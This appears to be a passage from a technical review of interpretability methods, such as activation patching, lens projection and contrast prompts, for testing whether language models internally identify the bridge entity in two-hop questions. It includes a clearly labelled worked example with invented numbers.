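Probabilities over a fixed list of candidates also seem to work better than free text. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested four oracles on finding a secret word that fine-tuning had put into a model. For every oracle, scoring each candidate directly was more accurate than generating an answer, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method they tried. The oracles' stated confidence gave no useful signal. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps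 the candidates fixed and swaps the hidden state to check that the ranking changes with it. For Lennon, the candidates could be the birthplaces of twenty singers.

Text-only access tests whether the model can answer from the source text alone. A researcher gives the model the text and the question in ordinary words, with no patching. If the model answers correctly, a correct answer with the hidden state can't show that the state adds anything to the text. One phrasing isn't enough, since a model can fail on an awkward question and do well on a plain one. Li and colleagues found that slightly rewording the extraction prompt lowered accuracy on one task by as much as 60%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses 32 phrasings of each question about the writer's age and native language, once with the original text and once with the descriptions of its hidden states.

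None of these three controls addresses lookup, because a hidden state that encoded only Lennon's identity would pass all of them. Testing for lookup requires patching late enough to skip the layers that retrieve facts. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the processing that an answer needed at a name ended at about layer 5 on average, and at about layer 14 for the backup paths. If the model still outputs "Liverpool" when the patch goes in at layer 16 of 32, it is much less likely to have retrieved the answer after the patch, though attention heads that link names to attributes could still have supplied it.

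A failure at layer 16 would be ambiguous with the prompt "The birthplace of x". The placeholder comes last, so the patch also erases any information about the relation that had built up at "x", and few layers remain to rebuild it. Placing the placeholder earlier, as in "x was born in the city of", avoids this. The relation then builds up at the final token as usual, and attention can extract the birthplace from the patched state in the upper layers. However, the words after "x" can attend to the original placeholder in the layers below the patch. Overwriting "x" at every layer would remove the placeholder, but it would also put the state back into the early layers, which would allow the lookup again. A compromise is to use the neutral "a singer" state at "x" in the lower layers and insert Lennon's state only from the target layer up.

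## Measuring at a description instead of a name

The vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" would have to hold facts about the song and about John Lennon, and there seems to be room for both. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on prompts that describe eight characters, each with one of 15 traits such as patience or honesty, and found that the state at a single token can represent several entities at once. Those characters exist only in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model adds a remembered singer to its representation of a song. But it does mean that finding the song in the state isn't evidence that Lennon is absent.

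Discriminating attributes remove part of the overlap, and the choice of token and of contrast prompts can remove more.

### Where the description should end

In "Imagine's performer", the state at "performer" can still draw on everything at "Imagine", but it doesn't start from the song's own vector. Geva and colleagues found a much lower attributes rate just after a name than at the name's last token, so less of the song's vocabulary should carry over. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) measures at the token of the first relation, the equivalent of "performer" here. By layer 5, lens projection gives the bridge entity a high probability at that token.

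This word order has its own drawbacks. "Performer" has general associations, such as stages and audiences. The model may also look up the performer at "Imagine" and then move the result to the next token, or it may look them up at "performer" itself. Either could happen late, leaving fewer layers to add facts about Lennon, so a low score at "performer" might mean only that the model hadn't added those facts yet.

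The clearest advice on how to end a description comes from knowledge editing. Shi trained models so that the state at the end of a description matched the state for a newly assigned entity. Some early descriptions ended in a verb or preposition, as in "the continent where s is located". The training then associated the word "located" with the new entity, and the model answered some longer questions with "located". Switching to noun phrases raised accuracy on those questions from 0.69 to 0.92. Shi concludes that a description must end on a token that refers only to the bridge entity.

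This rule needs some care when applied to measurement. Reading a state doesn't change the model, so "located" can't gain a new meaning, though a verb's state probably has more to do with the next word. Shi also accepts both word orders, and "the country of citizenship of s" ends on the name of another entity. Taken literally, the rule favours "Imagine's performer", but Shi didn't compare the two orders, so there is no evidence yet that this one gives a cleaner reading.

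Punctuation can also change which token is measured. Yang and colleagues put titles in quotation marks, as in "the singer of 'Superstition'", and took the hidden state at the last token of the whole description. For songs, that token is presumably the closing quotation mark rather than part of the title. Other descriptions in their dataset end in "capital", "born" or "university", so their averages mix several kinds of ending.

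The content of the description may also limit what its tokens hold. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) tested whether the words around an entity store information about it, by blocking attention from the position that produces the answer to the entity's own tokens. Generally, the surrounding words stored none, and the words of a description did so only when the description was true of the entity and closely associated with it. Unlike two-hop questions, these prompts also contained the entity's name. Still, a singer's best-known song is probably a better starting point than an obscure one.

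### Scoring the name

Most published measurements at descriptions look for the bridge entity's name. Yang and colleagues call their measure the internal entity recall score. For a two-hop prompt $\tau$ with bridge entity $e_2$, it is

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2, \tau) = \log \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{\ell})\big)_{\text{first token of } e_2}$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the state at the last token of the description, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" for Stevie Wonder.

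A single score of this kind means little, because some first tokens are common everywhere. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each of 45,595 two-hop prompts, covering 52 combinations of relations, with two contrast prompts. Entity substitution changes the song, for example to "the singer of 'Thriller'". Relation substitution keeps the song and changes the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They then counted how often the score for Stevie Wonder was higher in the original prompt. If the description made no difference, this would happen about half the time. The table shows the share at the best layer:

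| Model | Entity substitution | Relation substitution |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71% | 63% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 72% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78% | 76% |

Entity substitution gives weaker evidence than relation substitution, although its percentages are higher. Ordinary enrichment of the song would raise Stevie Wonder's score even without the words "the singer of". Relation substitution holds the song constant, so it is a better test of whether the description matters.

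The layers where the results peak suggest the same conclusion. In the 7B model, the result for entity substitution peaks at layer 31, the last one, where the score is the model's prediction for the next word. The result for relation substitution peaks at layer 20, well before the output.

These percentages are also easy to misread as the share of descriptions that the model resolves. Suppose the score always rises when the model has recalled Stevie Wonder and rises half the time when it hasn't. If the model recalls the entity in a share $p$ of prompts, the score rises in a share

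$$f = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = 2f - 1$$

Under this assumption, a result of 63% corresponds to recall in 26% of prompts, and 71% corresponds to 42%. The assumption is crude, but it shows how much the raw figures would overstate recall if read as success rates.

The substitute relations are a weakness of the study. For songs, they also include "a critic of" and "a rival of", which don't pick out anyone in particular. For countries, many are negations, such as "the country which does not have Warsaw as its capital". A model may well represent Poland when it reads that, and the contrast would then hide real recall. An odd phrase could also exaggerate recall by lowering the score for reasons unrelated to who sang the song.

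Results also vary widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. In the 70B model, 34 of the 52 combinations had a peak above 80% for entity substitution, and 38 did for relation substitution. Entity substitution reached 100% on prompts that ask for the president of a country identified by its national anthem. But there are only 38 of these prompts, and the anthem's title can reveal the country, as "Azat u ankakh Artsakh" does for the Republic of Artsakh.

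Yang and colleagues checked their score by nudging the hidden state in the direction that raises it. In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, this usually made the model more likely to write the entity's name after a comma, as in "the author of the novel Ubik, Philip K. Dick". So the score tracks the model's readiness to name the entity.

The name may still rank far from the top of the list when its score rises. Shi took 1,302 works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B could name. The author was among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works at the end of "s was written by", where s is the title. The author was among the top ten for at most 0.1% of the works at the end of the description in "The person who wrote s died in", at every layer from 8 to 26. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible. Yang and colleagues would count a name's move from 20,000th place to 5,000th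 as an increase, while Shi would count it as a miss. A lens would also naturally show an author's name after "written by" rather than after a title, because the name would come next in the text there.

### Getting the model to write the name

Biran and colleagues used patching instead. They copied the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into the prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with short descriptions, and checked whether the model wrote "John Lennon". They tested questions that the model answered correctly and questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. In both groups, the model could complete "The performer of Imagine is".

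| Model | Name found, right answers | Name found, wrong answers | Mean first layer, right answers | Mean first layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The name appeared in 41–78% of cases. In three of the six models, the rate was nearly the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the wrong answers, since the name tended to appear in later layers when the model failed. The clearest case is LLaMA 3 8B, where the average layer was 8.9 for right answers and 11.9 for wrong ones, although the rates were equal. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the name appeared slightly earlier when the answer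 was wrong.

Biran and colleagues patched each state into every target layer and sampled three texts each time, which makes 96 texts per state in a model with 32 layers. A question seems to count as a success if a state from any source layer works, so each question gets about 3,072 chances. This inflates the success rate in the same way as trying every target layer for an extraction prompt. If a state with no information about Lennon produced his name once in 5,000 texts, and the texts were independent, about 46% of questions would still count as successes.

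The real inflation is smaller because the texts aren't independent. Luck also doesn't explain where the successes occur. In LLaMA 2 13B, they cluster at early source layers. A second group at later source layers occurs almost only when the state is inserted after the final layer, and lens projection would find roughly the same group.

The table lacks a contrast prompt. To interpret the 46%, we need to know how often the same procedure produces "John Lennon" from "the drummer on Imagine", which names the same song but refers to a different person. If that figure were 40%, nearly all the successes would come from the song. A state from "the performer of Heroes", which refers to David Bowie, would show how often Lennon's name turns up because he is a famous singer.

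A later study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), introduced SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions chosen so that the first entity and the answer never appear together in some 4.8 billion documents. Models are therefore unlikely to have learned a direct link between the two. The best models of the time combined two known facts in more than 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 6% when it was a year, as in "the year Scarlett Johansson was born".

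The researchers then ran the patching test on Mistral 7B. They replaced Syria in the reading prompt with the video game StarCraft, because an example about a country might have led the model to name countries. Across the layers, the model wrote the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. They show this in heat maps but don't give overall rates.

This pattern would be expected if success on these questions depends on forming a representation of the bridge. But the reading prompt may favour countries even without Syria. Its examples are a game, an actor and a company, each with a short description, and "1984" fits that format less well than "Cambodia" does. The number of common answers also differs between the types, though the researchers removed questions where other models could guess the country from the person's or university's name. SOCRATES has only 166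 questions with a country as the bridge, compared with 6,975 with a year, so the map for countries is based on a small sample. A contrast prompt within each type would have distinguished these explanations.

### Descriptions of ordinary objects

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used much stricter controls on a simpler task. It gave three small models definitions of 200 everyday objects. Each prompt contained three worked examples (a hammock, a teapot and a stethoscope), then a new definition, and ended with "This object is called". The main measurements use the hidden state at "called".

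One test compares that state with the state at the end of the object's name in a sentence that has no definition. The right name competes with ten others that are about as familiar to the model and about as long. The score is one divided by the right name's rank, so random ordering would give an average of

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{11}\right) \approx 0.27$$

Another test patches the state into a separate prompt and compares the probabilities of the same eleven names. For the main set of definitions, the best layers gave these scores:

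| Measure | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the name's state | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Patching into a reading prompt | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The similarity test easily identifies the name from the same states on which the reading prompt performs close to chance, so failing to decode a name by patching doesn't show that the information is missing. The small models may be bad at following the reading prompt. Cárdenas Piepereit also patched each state into the same layer it came from, whereas Biran and colleagues tried every combination of layers.

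Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether the states can cause the model to name the object, by copying them into a naming prompt with no real definition and measuring the change in the name's log probability. A gain of 1 makes the name about 2.7 times as likely. Copying the states of all the definition's tokens at half depth gave gains of 6.8 to 16.6 compared with copying states from the definitions of other objects. Large gains are unsurprising here because copying every state nearly amounts to copying the definition. Compared with the definition of a similar object, the gain was only 0.8 to 3.9.

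With the single state at "called", the main definitions gave a gain of at most 0.15 over other objects at half depth, and none over similar ones. At three quarters of the depth, the gains over similar objects were 0.7 to 4.3, and lens projection also ranked the right name well above chance. Late in the model, however, the state at "called" is used to predict the next word, which is the name, so these later gains and rankings are weak evidence that reading a description produces an early representation of the object.

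The results transfer only partly to two-hop questions, because "the performer of Imagine" isn't followed by a request for the performer's name and its last token isn't "called". Common nouns are also a weak test of enrichment with attributes, because a definition of a teapot already contains most of what there is to know about teapots, whereas a description of Lennon by his song leaves out his birthplace, his mother and his first band. The controls do transfer, especially the comparison with a similar object, which removed most of an apparently large effect.

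### Testing for attributes

No published study seems to have computed attributes rates at descriptions, or measured extraction accuracy there over a set of facts about the bridge entity. The following steps are a proposed way to do so, based on the methods used for names.

1. Choose two-hop questions where the model can name the bridge entity from the description and can state several of its discriminating attributes when asked directly.
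2. For each question, write the description, three contrast prompts and a version with the name. For Lennon, these could be "the performer of Imagine", "the performer of Heroes", "the drummer on Imagine", "the drummer on Heroes" and "John Lennon". Put the same words before each, such as "The spouse of".
3. Remove any attribute that is also true of a person in the contrast prompts. Bowie played the harmonica too, so that value would go.
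4. Run the model on all five versions and save the state at the end of each phrase after every layer.
5. Score all five states against Lennon's attributes, with either the attributes rate or extraction accuracy. For extraction, fix the target layer in advance.
6. At each layer, subtract the contrast scores from the score for the description, and average the differences over all the questions.

Existing datasets cover some of this. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) extends the questions of Biran and colleagues to several languages and includes a version of each question that names the bridge entity. For example, it pairs "The capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper" with "the capital of Canada". A researcher would still need to add the contrast prompts and the attribute sets.

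Let $S^{\ell}(r, e)$ be the score at layer $\ell$ for a description with relation $r$ and entity $e$. With $r_1$ for "performer", $r_1'$ for "drummer", $e_1$ for "Imagine" and $e_1'$ for "Heroes", the two main differences are

$$\Delta_{\text{entity}}^{\ell} = S^{\ell}(r_1, e_1) - S^{\ell}(r_1, e_1')$$

$$\Delta_{\text{relation}}^{\ell} = S^{\ell}(r_1, e_1) - S^{\ell}(r_1', e_1)$$

Comparing against a description with a different song controls for hits that come from the word "performer", which suggests facts about singers in general. Comparing against a description with a different relation controls for hits that come from the song, including associations that the attribute list failed to exclude. If the description itself leads the model to add facts about Lennon, both differences should be positive.

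The fourth description, "the drummer on Heroes", shows whether the two influences simply add up:

$$I^{\ell} = \big[S^{\ell}(r_1, e_1) - S^{\ell}(r_1', e_1)\big] - \big[S^{\ell}(r_1, e_1') - S^{\ell}(r_1', e_1')\big]$$

If "performer" adds some singer-related hits to any song, and "Imagine" adds some Lennon-related hits to any relation, $I$ will be zero. A positive value means that combining "performer" and "Imagine" adds something that neither adds alone.

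The name provides a ceiling. A state at "John Lennon" won't yield all of Lennon's attributes, so a description shouldn't have to either. The share of the possible gain that the description achieves over the relation contrast is

$$C^{\ell} = \frac{S^{\ell}(r_1, e_1) - S^{\ell}(r_1', e_1)}{S^{\ell}(\text{name}) - S^{\ell}(r_1', e_1)}$$

If the name scores barely higher than the contrast at a layer, the denominator is close to zero and the test can't detect much there, whatever the description's score.

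A substitute relation should refer to someone other than Lennon and be normal English. "The producer of Imagine" fails the first test because Lennon co-produced the song, and "a rival of Imagine" fails the second. "The drummer on Imagine" passes both, since the drummer was Alan White. However, a model that hasn't learned who the drummer was may still resolve the phrase to Lennon, the person it associates most with the song. The relation contrast would then subtract some real enrichment with facts about Lennon, so a small difference is weaker evidence than a large one.

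A harder version of entity substitution uses "the performer of My Sweet Lord", which refers to George Harrison. Harrison was also born in Liverpool and played in the Quarrymen, so step 3 would remove two of Lennon's best attributes. Only a few, such as 1940 and Julia, would remain to distinguish Lennon from Harrison, so this test needs far more questions than the comparison with Bowie.

Word order determines which contrast keeps the last token fixed. "The performer of Imagine" and "the drummer on Imagine" both end in "Imagine", so any difference between their hidden states at that token must come from earlier words. In the possessive order, the same is true of phrases that name different entities, such as "Imagine's performer" and "Heroes' performer". Running the test in both orders would show whether a result depends on the last token.

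The opening words also matter, because a neutral opening like "This is about", which Shi uses to read states for names, keeps the second relation out of the state. But the model might process the description differently when no question depends on it, so it makes sense to test openings with and without a question.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher applies these steps to 300 questions and measures extraction accuracy in a model with 32 layers. The figures in this table are made up. The phrases about Lennon and Bowie stand for the corresponding phrases in all 300 questions.

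| State taken from the end of | Layer 6 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| "the performer of Imagine" | 10% | 31% |
| "the performer of Heroes" | 6% | 9% |
| "the drummer on Imagine" | 10% | 22% |
| "the drummer on Heroes" | 6% | 8% |
| "John Lennon" | 40% | 58% |

At layer 6, the description of Lennon scores 4 points higher than the same phrase about another song. But "the drummer on Imagine" scores just as high, so those 4 points come from the song. Lennon's name already scores 40%, so the test can detect his attributes at this layer, and the description hasn't produced them.

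At layer 16, changing the song lowers the score by 22 points, from 31% to 9%. A researcher who ran only this contrast would probably report a strong result. Changing the relation lowers it by just 9 points, from 31% to 22%, so most of the apparent effect appears even when the description refers to the drummer. The remaining part is specific to the combination of relation and song:

$$I = (31 - 22) - (9 - 8) = 8 \text{ points}$$

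The description also achieves only a quarter of the possible gain:

$$C = \frac{31 - 22}{58 - 22} = 25\%$$

An average like this could arise if the model adds a few of the attributes in nearly every question, or if it adds most of them in a quarter of the questions and none in the rest. Plotting the difference for each question would show which happened.

Sample size matters because each question has only a handful of attributes. If the difference between the description and the relation contrast has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, its standard error with 300 questions is $30/\sqrt{300} \approx 1.7$ points, so a difference of 9 points is clearly above zero. With 50 questions the standard error is 4.2 points, and the same difference is barely distinguishable from chance, even before correcting for the researcher having looked at 32 layers.

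## Whether enrichment shows that the first hop was resolved

Suppose the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" yields Liverpool, 1940 and Julia, and the contrast prompts yield them much less often. It is tempting to conclude that the model has worked out who the phrase refers to. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. John Lennon's attributes are decodable from the state at the end of the description.
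2. The song, the relation and the reading prompt don't explain them.
3. The best remaining explanation is that the model has identified Lennon.
4. So the model has resolved the first hop.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well the alternatives can be ruled out. The main alternative is association, in which the hidden state contains whatever the model associates with the words "performer" and "Imagine", without the model resolving them to a particular person. Each of the four steps can also fail in a different way.

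### A reader that resolves the description

It matters less here whether the reader looks up Lennon's birthplace after the patch. If the reader produces "Liverpool" because the state encodes Lennon's identity, the state contains what premise 1 requires.

Patching can give a false positive when a state holds "performer" and "Imagine" separately. If that state is patched into an early layer, the layers after it could work out who performed the song, though the original run may never have resolved this first hop. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity's name mostly in states from early layers and concluded that the knowledge needed for the first hop must be in those layers. That conclusion assumes that the layers after the patch didn't resolve the hop. A late patch or a lens gives better support for premise 1 because few or no layers remain that could resolve it.

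### A title that gives the bridge away

Premise 2 is doubtful for "the country where the University of Washington is located". Because the name contains an American place, the hidden state at "Washington" would probably yield the dollar and Congress even if the model had never learned where the university is. Removing the university's own attributes from the list doesn't help, since the dollar isn't one of them. Changing the relation, as in "the founder of the University of Washington", would show that the name alone can yield the dollar, because the dollar would appear there too. But it would appear there whether or not the model had resolved the original description, so this comparison can't show whether it had.

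Yang and colleagues dealt with this in SOCRATES by asking two other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone. They dropped the question if either model was right. Neither model guessed correctly for Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, or for the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

The relation can cause the same problem. Chughtai and colleagues found relation heads, which would promote countries after "the country where" almost regardless of the name. A contrast prompt without the name, such as "the country where the university is located", shows which attributes the wording produces by itself.

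### Identification and association

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, set out the alternatives for a question that asks for the first letter of a banana's colour. A model could:

- retrieve "yellow" and then take its first letter;
- retrieve "first letter of the colour's name" as a single attribute of bananas;
- produce "y" because "banana", "color" and "letter" are all statistically linked to it;
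- bring up several colours at once, such as yellow, brown and green, and take the first letter of each.

They argue for the last of these. On 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as what the calling code is in the country where someone was born, several countries rose together in the lens projections of the middle layers. From about two thirds of the way through the models, a linear formula based on the scores of 117 countries explained more than half of the variation in the final scores of the possible answers. The countries that scored highest also tended to be the ones whose answers scored highest at the end.

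Shalev and colleagues reason that if "banana" were separately associated with "yellow" and "y", the ranking of yellow, brown and green would have little reason to match the ranking of y, b and g. The match is decent evidence against the simplest kind of association. Popularity weakens this evidence, because well-known countries tend to have well-known capitals, which could put both lists in the same order. The study also includes no causal test. Its questions come from a dataset that Yang and colleagues later checked against a large text collection. For 85% of the questions, the person and the answer appeared together at least once, so direct links between the two are quite possible.

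The best evidence that models can skip the bridge entity comes from Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They gave Llama 3 3B ten solved examples and then a new input, and used lens projection to look for the intermediate step. When the model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly as an intermediate step. When it turned a film into its director's birth year (*Cape Fear* into 1942, for Martin Scorsese), the director didn't show up at all, even when the year was right. In 82% of cases, the intermediate value was either near the top of the ranking at some layer or nearly absent throughout.

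Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate value was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$) and much more closely related to the geometry of the embeddings ($r^2 = 0.65$). The model tended to skip the intermediate step when adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding produced roughly the answer's embedding. A second decoding method gave similar results.

However, these prompts consisted only of pairs, such as a film and a year, and never mentioned directors. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out the relations to avoid nudging the model towards the two-step route. A phrase like "the director of Cape Fear" may well have that effect. The study shows that direct routes exist, but it doesn't show how often a model takes one after reading a description.

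Even when a lens can read the bridge entity from a hidden state, the model may not have identified that entity. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts. Early in training, when the model had memorised the facts but couldn't answer new two-hop questions, lens projection already recovered the bridge entity from 92% of the relevant states. But when they moved such a state into a different question, the model almost never treated it as that entity. Two-hop answers improved only later, as the states for the same entity in different questions became similar.

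This suggests a stricter standard for premise 3: a model has identified an entity when different descriptions of it lead to interchangeable states. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* applied this standard to another model trained on invented facts. It replaced the bridge's state with one from a different fact about the same entity and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The swaps began to preserve the answer at about the same time as the model began to answer new two-hop questions.

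For Lennon, "the performer of Imagine" and "the author of In His Own Write" (his 1964 book) should lead to similar states. Both states should be less similar to the one for "the author of Blackbird Singing", which is by Paul McCartney. This test isn't decisive either, because the song and the book are both associated with Lennon and could bring up some of the same words.

A more direct test for association uses attributes that appear often in texts about Lennon but hardly ever in texts about the song. SOCRATES already uses similar document counts to separate the first entity from the answer. If the state yields such attributes, the model is very unlikely to have got them from the title alone. It might still have gone from "Imagine" to "Lennon" and from there to "harmonica" by loose association. But that route passes through Lennon, so association and identification would then differ only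 in degree.

### Final answers that appear before the bridge

If the hops happen in order, the bridge should appear before the answer. Most of the evidence that they do comes from two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on chains of up to four hops from MQuAKE, a dataset that also lists the intermediate facts. The main analysis covers questions where the model answered both the full question and each separate hop correctly. Llama 3 had 609 such questions with two hops, 330 with three and 275 with four, while GPT-J had 233, 133 and 42.

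The researchers patched hidden states into the same reading prompt that Biran and colleagues used. For each entity in the chain, they recorded the earliest layer whose state made the model write its name. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the entity named in the question, and for the final answer at the last token of the question. These are the average layers:

| Model and number of hops | First bridge | Final answer |
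|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J, two | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four | 5.37 | 9.47 |

In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. Attention can only draw on states from lower layers, so an answer present at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge entity that forms at layer 6.

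The paper's finding of no inversion for two-hop questions holds only on average. Among the Llama 3 questions where both entities could be found, the answer came first in 37% of those with two hops, 46% of those with three and 70% of those with four. Both entities could be found in fewer than half of the two-hop and four-hop questions.

To explain the pattern, the researchers keep the 2023 account, in which early MLPs recall and later attention extracts, and add that recall also happens across tokens. By the end of a question, the accumulated wording can bring up the answer directly, without each bridge first becoming decodable. In simplified form, the probability of a correct answer to a question with $n$ hops is

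$$P(\text{correct}) \approx q_{\text{hops}}\, h_1 h_2 \cdots h_n + q_{\text{direct}}\, d$$

Here $q_{\text{hops}}$ and $q_{\text{direct}}$ are the probabilities that the model goes hop by hop or recalls the answer directly, $h_i$ is the chance that hop $i$ succeeds, and $d$ is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. Under this formula, direct recall would matter more in longer chains because every hop has to succeed. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, a two-hop chain succeeds 64% of the time and a four-hop chain 41%. The researchers compare direct recall to intuition, and their causal tests suggest that GPT-J relies on direct recall more than Llama 3 does.

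An obvious reply is that the early answers are noise. States from the first few layers often make the model write more or less random text, and random text often mentions countries and cities. The researchers raise this problem themselves and tried three filters:

- The global filter scores each generated text by its similarity to the question and discards the least similar ones across the whole dataset.
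- The local filter does the same separately for each question.
- The layer filter ignores states from below a chosen layer.

Most filter settings changed the results little, so the paper reports the strictest ones, in which the global or local filter discards 90% of the texts. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the answer still came before the first bridge on average, at layer 5.76 compared with 5.93 under the global filter and 5.10 compared with 5.88 under the local one. The gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 (practically a tie) under the global filter and 0.78 under the local one. In GPT-J, the first bridge still came before the answer on average under both filters.

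The filters also don't rule out chance. A text that resembles a question about countries may name a country at random, and it could be the right one. The earliest layer with a hit is very sensitive to such luck. Suppose each state goes into 32 target layers with three texts each, and a meaningless state produces the answer once in 500 texts. Each source layer then has a 17% chance of a hit, and the first hit comes on average at about the sixth layer. Common answers would appear earlier still, so if longer chains more often end in a common answer, such as a country, noise alone could produce an inversion that grows with the number of hops. Counting how often states from unrelated questions produce the same answer would show how much of the effect is real.

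Inversion probably occurs in some questions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. It doesn't refute premise 3, since a model can both recall an answer directly and identify the bridge, but it means that a correct answer adds little evidence that the model identified Lennon.

When a description follows "The spouse of", a model could jump straight to Yoko Ono and then add facts about her husband. Lennon's attributes would then be a result of the answer rather than a step towards it. At the named entity's token in GPT-J's two-hop questions, the answer did appear slightly before the bridge on average (layer 3.81 compared with 4.35). This is weak evidence, because the order reversed under the global filter and the two were almost level under the local one. Testing the description after a neutral opening, such as "This is about", would rule out this possibility.

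### Identifying Lennon without resolving the phrase

Premise 4 can fail even when the model has clearly identified Lennon. A model that defaults to Lennon for "the drummer on Imagine" might do the same for "the performer of Imagine", where Lennon happens to be correct. It would then have identified him without using the relation. Only a difference between the results for the two phrases shows that the model used the relation.

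The model may also resolve the phrase only partly, to "a British musician" or "one of the Beatles". Suppose the state is a mixture of candidates, and candidate $c$ has weight $w_c$. An attribute $v$ then gets support from every candidate it is true of:

$$\text{support}(v) = \sum_{c \,:\, v \in A(c)} w_c$$

A state could give Lennon and McCartney weights of 0.3 each, and George Harrison and Ringo Starr 0.2 each. All four were born in Liverpool, so Liverpool gets 1.0. The Quarrymen get 0.8, because only Starr was never a member. The birth year 1940 gets 0.5, because Starr was born that year too. Lennon's mother, Julia, gets 0.3. This state would do well on most of Lennon's discriminating attributes even though it gives McCartney the same weight.

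The results of Shalev and colleagues suggest that such mixtures occur, even when there is nobody to identify. When they asked the same kinds of questions about 100 invented people, the linear formulas they had fitted to real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation in the answers' scores. So a model can retrieve plausible countries, and then the matching answers, for an invented person. "The performer of" followed by an invented title would be a useful extra contrast, because any attributes it yields can only be typical of performers or suggested by the title.

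A researcher can estimate how far the model has resolved a description by ordering the attributes from general to specific and finding the most specific one they can decode. For Lennon, the order might be singer, British, Liverpool, the Quarrymen and Julia. Specific facts are harder to decode in any case, so the researcher needs to compare each level with the state at Lennon's name. If they can decode "Julia" from the name but nothing more specific than "Liverpool" from the description, the model has probably narrowed the candidates without choosing one.

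A question may require only partial resolution of the first hop. The fact that the performer of "Imagine" was British is enough to answer "London" when the question asks for the capital of the country he came from, but not enough to name his spouse. Whether the first hop counts as resolved therefore depends partly on the second hop.

### Four possible results

It helps to look for the name and the attributes separately. This table lists the main explanations for each combination of results and the measurements that would tell them apart.

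| Found at the description | Possible explanations | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Name and attributes | The model has identified Lennon; the song brings up both by association; the reader resolved the phrase after the patch | Compare with "the drummer on Imagine"; patch at a late layer; swap in the state from another description of Lennon |
| Attributes only | The model has identified Lennon, but the lens favours words that could come next; it has narrowed the phrase down to a group; the attributes come from the song | Score Lennon's full name against those of similar singers; test facts that differ within the group; use attributes that rarely appear in texts about the song |
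| Name only | The name is present as a fact about the song; the model has identified Lennon but not yet added facts about him; the facts are there in a form the decoder misses | Change the relation; follow the attributes through later layers and tokens; run the same decoder on the name "John Lennon" |
| Neither | The model went straight to the answer; it failed to resolve the phrase; the information is elsewhere or unreadable | Check that the model can name the performer when asked; test other tokens; compare the state with the one at Lennon's name |

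Finding both Lennon's name and his attributes supports the argument most strongly, but the two aren't independent evidence. A text about "Imagine" is likely to mention both Lennon and Liverpool, so one association with the song can produce both hits. Finding only attributes can be stronger evidence than finding only the name if the attributes are specific to Lennon, because the name is itself an attribute of the song.

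We would also expect to find only the name if the model resolves the phrase late, because it may have few layers left to add facts about Lennon after retrieving his name. The model would then have resolved the first hop with hardly any enrichment, so the absence of attributes doesn't refute the conclusion in step 4.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

The facts may be at a different token from the one checked. Biran and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the whole question and found it in 25–75% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the answer was right. It first appeared there at a later layer than at the end of the description. For questions LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, the average first layer was 15.3 at the last token and 8.9 at the end of the description. A researcher who checks one token in the first third of the layers could miss these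 later appearances. Checking more tokens and layers also creates more chances for false hits, so the contrast prompts need the same number of checks.

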